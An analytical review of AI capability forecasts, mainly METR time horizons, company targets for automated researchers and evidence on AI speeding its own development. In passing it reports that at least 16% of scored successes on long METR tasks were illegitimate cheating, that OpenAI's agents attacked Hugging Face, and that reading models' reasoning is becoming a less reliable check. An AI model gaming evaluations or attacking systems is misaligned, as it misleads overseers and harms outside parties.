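Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function used in training reward models. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 24 minutes.

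An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. That rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. People often misread the horizon as the time the agent itself works, but agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and an employee who already knows the code would usually be faster.

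### Three forecasts with the same pace

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, but by August 2025 it was unclear whether that pace still held. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen decent arguments for even faster progress, which might have led to an eight-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5 fell far short of that. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days.

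In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour working day by mid-2026. Going from GPT-5's horizon to eight hours takes 1.8 doublings, so the prediction implied a doubling time of about 180 days.

Ajeya Cotra of Planned Obsolescence came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR. On 14 January 2026, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest reported horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. The best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median implied a doubling time of about 174 days, counting from that model's release in November 2025.

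All three forecasters thus ended up predicting nearly the same pace, between the long-run trend and the faster 2025 trend. The faster trend predicted progress better. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists METR's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days as of October 2026 (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days).

| Forecast | Implied doubling time | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
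| Greenblatt, 2025: doubling about every 170 days | 170 days | About 129 days | Met on time, but too slow |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025: eight hours by mid-2026 | About 180 days | About 12 hours in February 2026 | Met on time |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 174 days | Probably passed already | Not yet due |
| Cotra, March 2026: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 108 days or less | Beyond what METR's old tasks could measure | Not yet due |

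Greenblatt's verdict is based on whether models reached the forecast levels by the forecast dates, and they reached them early. The forecast underestimated the speed of progress, with a pace ratio of 1.3. Schrittwieser's prediction came true nearly five months early, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. It also holds if he meant eight hours of elapsed time, since an agent in *PostTrainBench* had already worked alone for more than nine. It would probably fail if he meant reliable work, because time horizons at 80% success are several times shorter.

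On 5 March, within two months of making her forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, one doubling short of her figure for December. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

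The true figure may lie between her two forecasts. If horizons kept doubling every 129 days from February, they would reach about 70 hours by the end of December, three times her January median and well above her 80th percentile.

Forecasters had reasonable grounds to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies could not keep rapidly increasing the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning once it took up a sizeable part of their budgets. Greenblatt had also expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 because the easiest gains from reinforcement learning were gone. By spring he had changed his mind, partly because he expected a large increase in computing power for training. The essay's forecast covers the period to the end of 2027.

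### How far to trust the numbers

The estimated 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is twelve times the bottom, a difference of about fifteen months of progress at the current pace. Even the lower end counts against Greenblatt's forecast, because doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's figure would have given only 4.8 hours by the time Opus 4.6 was released.

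The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth, and the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

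Cheating also inflates the results. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of those scored as successes were illegitimate.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler from late November 2026, redid METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error leaves the doubling time unchanged because it scales every horizon equally. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, a rise from two hours to four is really a rise from 52 minutes to 104, which is still one doubling.

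Schrittwieser's prediction holds up under this test. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12 hours by 2.3 gives 5.2 hours, which is less than a working day, but at 129 days per doubling, the best models would still have passed eight hours by about the end of April. The doubling time itself could be inaccurate if METR happened to assign its strongest people to the hardest tasks, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

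Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 could therefore take much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated progress while horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, but it can't explain the rapid growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already more than two hours.

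### Greenblatt's error on checkable software

Forecasts for other kinds of work can be badly wrong even when the trend on METR's tasks holds. In April 2026, Greenblatt described such a mistake in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected time horizons to be about 4 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. They turned out to be around 20 times longer, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible.

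Multiplying METR's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 by 4 gives 48 hours, or six working days. Multiplying it by 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. At 129 days per doubling, going from 48 to 240 hours would take about ten months. In March, Greenblatt's own estimate for such tasks was between a month and several years.

He had known that companies can train models more easily on tasks with automatic checks, but he had not fully accounted for how these checks also help an agent while it works. An agent can write tests, run its program, fix whatever fails and repeat for as long as somebody pays for the computing. Bad decisions do little lasting damage because a later test usually exposes them.

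Greenblatt gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With one or two hours of written guidance and occasional reminders to keep going, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and the agents sometimes stopped before seriously attempting improvements. On a difficult AI research task, which involved improving something that experts had already optimised, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and at deciding which ones were worth pursuing.

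This kind of error recovery could also make task length grow faster than the trend. An agent that reliably notices and repairs its mistakes can in principle finish a task of any length, so each doubling becomes easier than the last. Greenblatt believes this has already happened for easily checked software. Cotra argues that dividing up work could also speed up growth. A one-hour job like finding a bug is hard to divide, but most projects that take a person months consist of smaller jobs that a team can share. If agents can do two-week jobs and keep good records, they might make steady progress on much larger projects. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a project well requires understanding the whole project.

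Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks would be years to decades. That prediction is not yet due. He also raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, but no further, because little AI research consists of such tasks. Writing a faster version of a well-specified experiment and building many internal tools qualify, but many experiments are expensive to run, and many others need judgement to design or interpret.

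### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026 Cotra also made ten forecasts about practical tasks, none of them specifically about building AI. In each of five areas she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed the forecasts on 13 August, with a lot of help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

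| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
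| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent game, such as a ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The two tasks marked "done" were completed on time, and the others are not yet due. It was unclear whether AI could write the journal paper. AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted it could explain the work well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra felt her prediction had been beaten "in spirit".

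She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count gives a weaker result. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage five of the ten by the end of December. At an even pace, it would have managed about three by mid-August, and it had managed three or four. But there is no reason to expect an even pace, and the count ignores how far AI was ahead of or behind her expectations on each task. It was well ahead in mathematics and roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

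Cotra pointed out that her list was biased toward tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. In the same set of forecasts, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. In August she did not think that early success on the smaller milestones should automatically raise that number.

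### Where the trend is a poor guide

Extending a recent trend was more accurate than most alternatives on these questions. It would have helped with Cybench, where some forecasters relied on how hard the test looked, and with time horizons, where three well-informed people expected progress to be slower than it had been that year. It was less accurate when scores approached a ceiling, as on SWE-bench Verified, or when a single model changed the starting point, as o3 did on FrontierMath. The largest errors come from applying a trend to kinds of work that weren't measured to establish it.

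*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with figures on how AI performs at real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the gap with OpenAI's figures widened between June and October.

In the spring, Greenblatt had put the gap between METR's tasks and typical work at AI companies at only a factor of two or three, and did not think it was growing quickly. His comparison isn't equivalent to Naam's, which used horizons inferred from newer models' scores on other benchmarks because METR had not measured them directly. Some of the gap could come from that inference, but the rest could easily be real. METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and has found in tests that agents do worse on messier tasks and when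 people judge the whole result.

METR has since begun to test models on much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published an update with these tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful.

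## Have AI companies met their own dates for automated researchers?

Unlike most people who forecast benchmark scores, an AI company that sets a date for its own automated researcher can affect the result, because it assigns the staff and chips and often decides what counts as success. OpenAI has already declared one such goal met. Anthropic's date for "powerful AI" and an older OpenAI date for a goal that involved automating safety research both fall in 2027.

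### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream in late October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced two internal goals for automating its research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to have, by September 2026, "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a large amount of computing power, and, by March 2028, a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger projects on its own.

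Pachocki warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Sam Altman called them "plausible" and recalled that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". In a recap on X, he wrote that the company might "totally fail" and that it aimed to run the systems on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Neither man gave a probability, and "plausible" could mean 30% or 70%, so the goal can't be given a Brier or log score.

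They presented the goals without a test for whether a system counted as an intern. In March 2026, Pachocki supplied one in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), describing a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". In April, on the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long it could work "mostly autonomously" and how specific its instructions had to be. An intern would be able to carry out a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently.

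On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Pachocki had publicly used the phrase "few days" six months earlier, so OpenAI did not coin it for this definition. But the definition is easier to meet than the original goal in one respect, because it does not require the intern to accelerate anyone's work. "Under human direction" also fits awkwardly with Pachocki's "mostly autonomously", though most people would expect an intern to have a supervisor.

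### What OpenAI's figures show

Much of OpenAI's evidence, including the 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, shows only that its researchers use agents heavily. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. By October the median had risen to $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Experiments per active experimenter reached a record, but OpenAI also had far more chips than in 2025.

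Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 workdays measure how long agents run, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total. These figures are easy to misread as measures of results, and Kahn (2026) described the 3.1 workdays as "research output" in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

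OpenAI's account of technical support is more informative. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Agents seem to have taken over some of this work from colleagues, but most troubleshooting is a much smaller job than a research task lasting several days.

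Success rates by task length are most relevant to the definition. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the new estimates OpenAI published on 18 November.

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

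OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so better delegation could explain some of the rise. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Even the longer tasks in the table take a person at most one working day, but the definition mentions tasks of a few days. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks and about 35% of the longer ones. The odds of success fell from 0.85 to 0.54, or 37% for each doubling of task length. As a rough extrapolation, if the odds kept falling at that rate, agents would complete about 17% of three-day tasks without help.

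That estimate depends heavily on the assumption. Agents would also do better with supervision, which the definition allows. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier data involved at least one human intervention. An intern who needed correcting on most three-day assignments could still be useful.

Some evidence also suggests that agents can handle larger jobs. Pachocki said in March that AI could do experiments in a weekend that would once have taken him a week to code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. Based on OpenAI's estimate of the time saved, GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training of the smaller Luna model was also a multi-day job. Agents wrote poor papers for Kirgis and colleagues, but this does not count against the intern goal because those agents had to turn open questions into research projects without direction.

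The October 2025 wording also required the intern to "meaningfully accelerate" researchers. OpenAI reported only that many of its staff thought this was happening. In a survey of 101 people for the November update, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but the result suggests that many respondents found the agents useful.

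The verdict on the intern goal is "met on time". The verdict would be "missed" if an intern had to finish most multi-day tasks unaided, but OpenAI had not promised that. The evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself. Gear Live (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

### The full researcher, due in 2028

The March 2028 goal is not yet due, but OpenAI has already described it in different ways. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher". In June 2026, he and Altman wrote only that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers. They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* leaves open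 whether the change was for technical or social reasons.

The June version is a separate and much easier prediction. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, which many people would call a significant fraction. In September, OpenAI again used the phrase "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", but described a system that works under human supervision. A system could therefore meet the June and September descriptions in March 2028 without meeting the original one.

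The intern's success is weak evidence about the harder goal, because a full researcher has to work out what to do. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced. In interviews for the November update, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

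In April, Pachocki also said he did not expect any system in 2026 to succeed if simply told to improve the model's capabilities or to solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend). That prediction runs through the end of December and looks likely to hold.

### "Very small discoveries"

About a week after the livestream, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) made a forecast about scientific discovery in general. The company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", though it acknowledged it could be wrong.

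Pachocki said that by April 2026 OpenAI had some very small discoveries, and that GPT-5.2 Pro had produced a few minor ideas that turned out to be quite impactful. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson (October 2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

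This discovery was more than very small. The 2026 forecast was met on time, but the forecast as a whole was much too cautious. OpenAI had allowed about 26 months for significant discoveries, counting only to the first day of 2028, and one arrived in 11, a pace ratio of about 2.4.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the October release because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. This does not affect the verdict, because the model needed to make only one real discovery, and a computer can check a version of the proof of the conjecture.

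Mathematics was probably the easiest field for the forecast to come true in. Pachocki said on the podcast that OpenAI used mathematics to guide its work because it is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematical problem than whether it has written good software. Testing an idea for training a better model may take a long and expensive experiment. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can make discoveries, but weaker evidence that OpenAI will have its automated AI researcher in 2028.

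### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic made a bolder prediction in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House's science and technology office. It expected "powerful AI" to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027", with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei had described such systems as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They would work alone for days or weeks, use a computer as a remote employee does, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

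In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published around the start of November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to turn this into something testable. On his reading, powerful AI could do three things:

- automate AI research and development almost completely, with progress at least as fast as human staff would achieve;
- do nearly all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
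- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. A system that Anthropic kept secret would still count.

Anthropic's level of confidence is less clear. Its blog post about the recommendations used the words "we expect", but the document it submitted said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's original essay was weaker still, saying that it might come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Greenblatt settled on about 50% as a reasonable interpretation of Anthropic's confidence, though his own estimate was about 6%.

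His main reason was that recent trends pointed to much slower progress. METR's trend at the time implied that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 16 hours, which is far short of automating a research company. He also expected the last few missing skills to cause delays, and thought powerful AI might come one to four years after automated engineering. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster. A sudden breakthrough could change this, but he thought such breakthroughs happen about once a decade.

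He had some sympathy for one counterargument. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do multi-step software work, and now it was fairly good at it. Someone who watched that happen might reasonably expect another eighteen months to be enough to automate engineering, and might distrust a trend with such a short history.

### The signs that should have appeared

Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, which reaches a comparable level in September 2027, and compressed it into about 60% of the time. Anthropic never endorsed the resulting timeline, but meeting the March 2027 date would have required some such acceleration unless progress came in a sudden jump.

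| Date | What the timeline required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers write very little code by hand, and AI completes most day-long engineering tasks | Roughly true for code at Anthropic; mixed evidence on tasks |
| June 2026 | AI completes most two-week tasks and can usually write production-ready software for running a model on a different chip | Not seen |
| September 2026 | AI completes most engineering tasks that take many months | Not seen |
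| October or November 2026 | AI can usually rebuild something as large as a compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch | Unclear; in the spring, agents did months of work on huge projects, but the code was poor |
| December 2026 | AI can do essentially all research engineering | Not seen by early December |

The March signs were surprisingly close to being met. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's time horizons to estimate performance on engineering tasks inside an AI company, so an eight-hour working day corresponds to a METR horizon of 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and at the recent pace the best models would have passed 16 hours by about the end of March. Greenblatt had not expected this level until December.

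OpenAI's figures suggest that halving was too generous. Its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, so they had presumably not mastered day-long tasks seven months earlier. The comparison is not exact, because these were research tasks that staff had chosen to delegate, and a task did not count as a success if anyone intervened even once. Anthropic's results were better. By the company's own automated assessment, Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended problems in May.

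The June signs failed on either measure. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, which would require a METR horizon of 160 hours before halving. The trend from February gives only about 24 hours by mid-June. OpenAI's 25% success rate on code for running models also counts against the timeline, because Greenblatt's example involves the same kind of work. By September, when the timeline called for tasks lasting many months, the trend had reached about 40 hours on METR's tasks, or 20 after halving.

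Greenblatt's timeline also had research engineers working five times as fast by September, which is harder to check. In August, Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast. That doesn't rule out the fivefold speedup, because by Greenblatt's reasoning, even making engineers ten times as fast might not double the pace of research.

Actual progress was therefore faster than Greenblatt expected and slower than Anthropic's date required. He had said in advance that this outcome would lead him to expect powerful AI sooner than before, and that Anthropic should probably expect it later. Even if all the June signs had appeared, he would have raised his estimate for early 2027 only to about 15%.

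Anthropic's prediction is not yet due. AI has already proved unsolved mathematical theorems, which Amodei's essay gave as an example of what powerful AI could do. But for the prediction to come true, most of the three kinds of automation on Greenblatt's list would have to appear within seven months. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That share would have to rise much further, and people would have to stop supervising nearly all of the work.

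If powerful AI does not arrive by the deadline, Greenblatt's 6% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.004 and a log score of −0.09 bits. If it does arrive, the forecast will get 0.88 and −4.1 bits. A 50% forecast would get 0.25 and −1 bit either way.

### The 2023 plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI set an earlier goal of this kind in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed within four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

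Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

OpenAI's four-year goal is not due until July 2027. The company still wants to automate alignment research, and argued in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. Agents have made progress on a problem that the Superalignment team introduced in late 2023, how to use a weaker model to train a stronger one. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents beat human experts on this and other tasks in 2026.

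The larger aim looks very unlikely to be met on time. OpenAI admitted in September that it did not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. In an essay published the same day, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Kahn reports. Pachocki also warned that reading the reasoning models write down as they work, one of the main ways of checking on them, was becoming less reliable.

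### Targets and forecasts

A target is what a company intends to bring about, which can differ from its forecast of what will happen. A company can sensibly set a target that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious date may motivate staff and attract money. It would be a mistake to read such a date as the company's median estimate.

OpenAI described its dates mainly as goals in October 2025, but others did not always take them that way. A reporter for The Information called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction". Greenblatt was unsure how much the 2028 date was a prediction and how much an ambitious goal. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also spoke of a prediction after the intern's success. He said at OpenAI's developer conference in late September that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would have the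 intern within twelve months. Companies' records will look better than they are if they call a date a goal when they might miss it and a prediction once they have met it.

A company can make its own prediction more likely to come true by putting effort into it. Altman called the two research goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, so the company was actively working towards them. A company can also cause a miss by withdrawing effort, as OpenAI did when it disbanded the Superalignment team. In July 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Pachocki now hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If OpenAI misses its 2028 date because of such a slowdown, the miss will be weak evidence about whether the technology was feasible.

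Meeting a target is weaker evidence of foresight when the company defines and grades the target itself. Suppose that companies with good foresight meet 80% of their targets, and that companies with poor foresight still meet 60% because they can work harder or choose a lenient definition. Someone who was 50% confident in a company's foresight should then be only 57% confident after one success. If poor forecasters without that control were right only 30% of the time, the same success would raise confidence to 73%. These percentages are invented, but OpenAI's intern target is closer to the first case.

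Companies could make their targets more informative by publishing the test along with the date and letting outsiders apply it. Those outsiders will still depend on what the companies show them. On 5 November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of research at Anthropic, but The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

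## Is AI speeding up its own development, as self-improvement forecasts said?

METR examined whether AI was making Anthropic's models improve faster, which is the central claim of recursive self-improvement forecasts, and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic redacted evidence on this question. In an earlier METR experiment, in 2025, AI made experienced programmers slower. Both results can be right, because speeding up a task, a researcher and a whole company are different things.

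### Why faster coding need not mean faster progress

By Amdahl's law, AI that makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster speeds up the whole by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose AI makes 60% of a research project four times as fast. A project that took 100 hours now takes 55, with 40 hours for the unchanged part and 15 for the rest, which is an overall speedup of about 1.8x. The unchanged part now takes up 73% of the time, up from 40%. Making the AI-assisted part eight times as fast instead of four would raise the overall speedup only to 2.1x, and no improvement in that part could raise it past 2.5x. The podcast host Rob Wiblin observes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding already takes up a shrinking share of staff time at AI companies as AI takes it over.

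Computing power is a second limit. Researchers test ideas by training models, and having an AI write the training program doesn't make the chips run faster. If a team has enough chips for ten large experiments a month, it can still run only ten, even if agents can prepare forty. The agents can still help by choosing better experiments or catching bugs before they ruin a run.

The evidence is mixed on how tight this limit is, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause runaway progress. If small experiments predict large ones well enough, better software alone might be sufficient. Large training runs can also take three months or more, and extra researchers can't do much to shorten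 them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. But the easy ideas go first. In their model, the loop sustains an acceleration only if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of further improvements is *a*, the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities is *b*, and the effect of those capabilities on the rate of improvements is *c*. In industries such as agriculture and semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, *a* + *bc* is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If AI became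 more useful in research and *c* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

One analysis measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' scores on about 40 benchmarks. It found that each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Its rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared was 9%. AI can therefore speed up research without setting off such an acceleration, although the 9% figure depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity and seems to be rising.

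### A trial that found a slowdown

People are not very good at judging their own productivity. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

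Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or the number of changes, which AI can increase without adding anything useful. Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoided that problem.

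Economists and machine-learning experts also predicted the result, after reading a detailed description of the study.

| Who made the estimate | Change in time with AI | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

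All three advance forecasts are rated "missed" and were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI, so even the low end is a slight slowdown. After finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The slowdown may not apply to most programming. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence for five, and stressed that many of the contributing factors were specific to this setting. METR later said it had considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers" (METR, 2025). The first lesson matters more for forecasts of self-improvement, because much of the evidence on research speed comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

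### The tasks that developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. When it reported the results in February 2026, it warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026). Among ten developers from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by 18%, an uplift of about 1.2x. Among the 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4%, or 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero.

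The true uplift was probably higher than measured. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial shows no uplift. All nine tasks take 36 hours without AI and 18 with it, an uplift of 2x.

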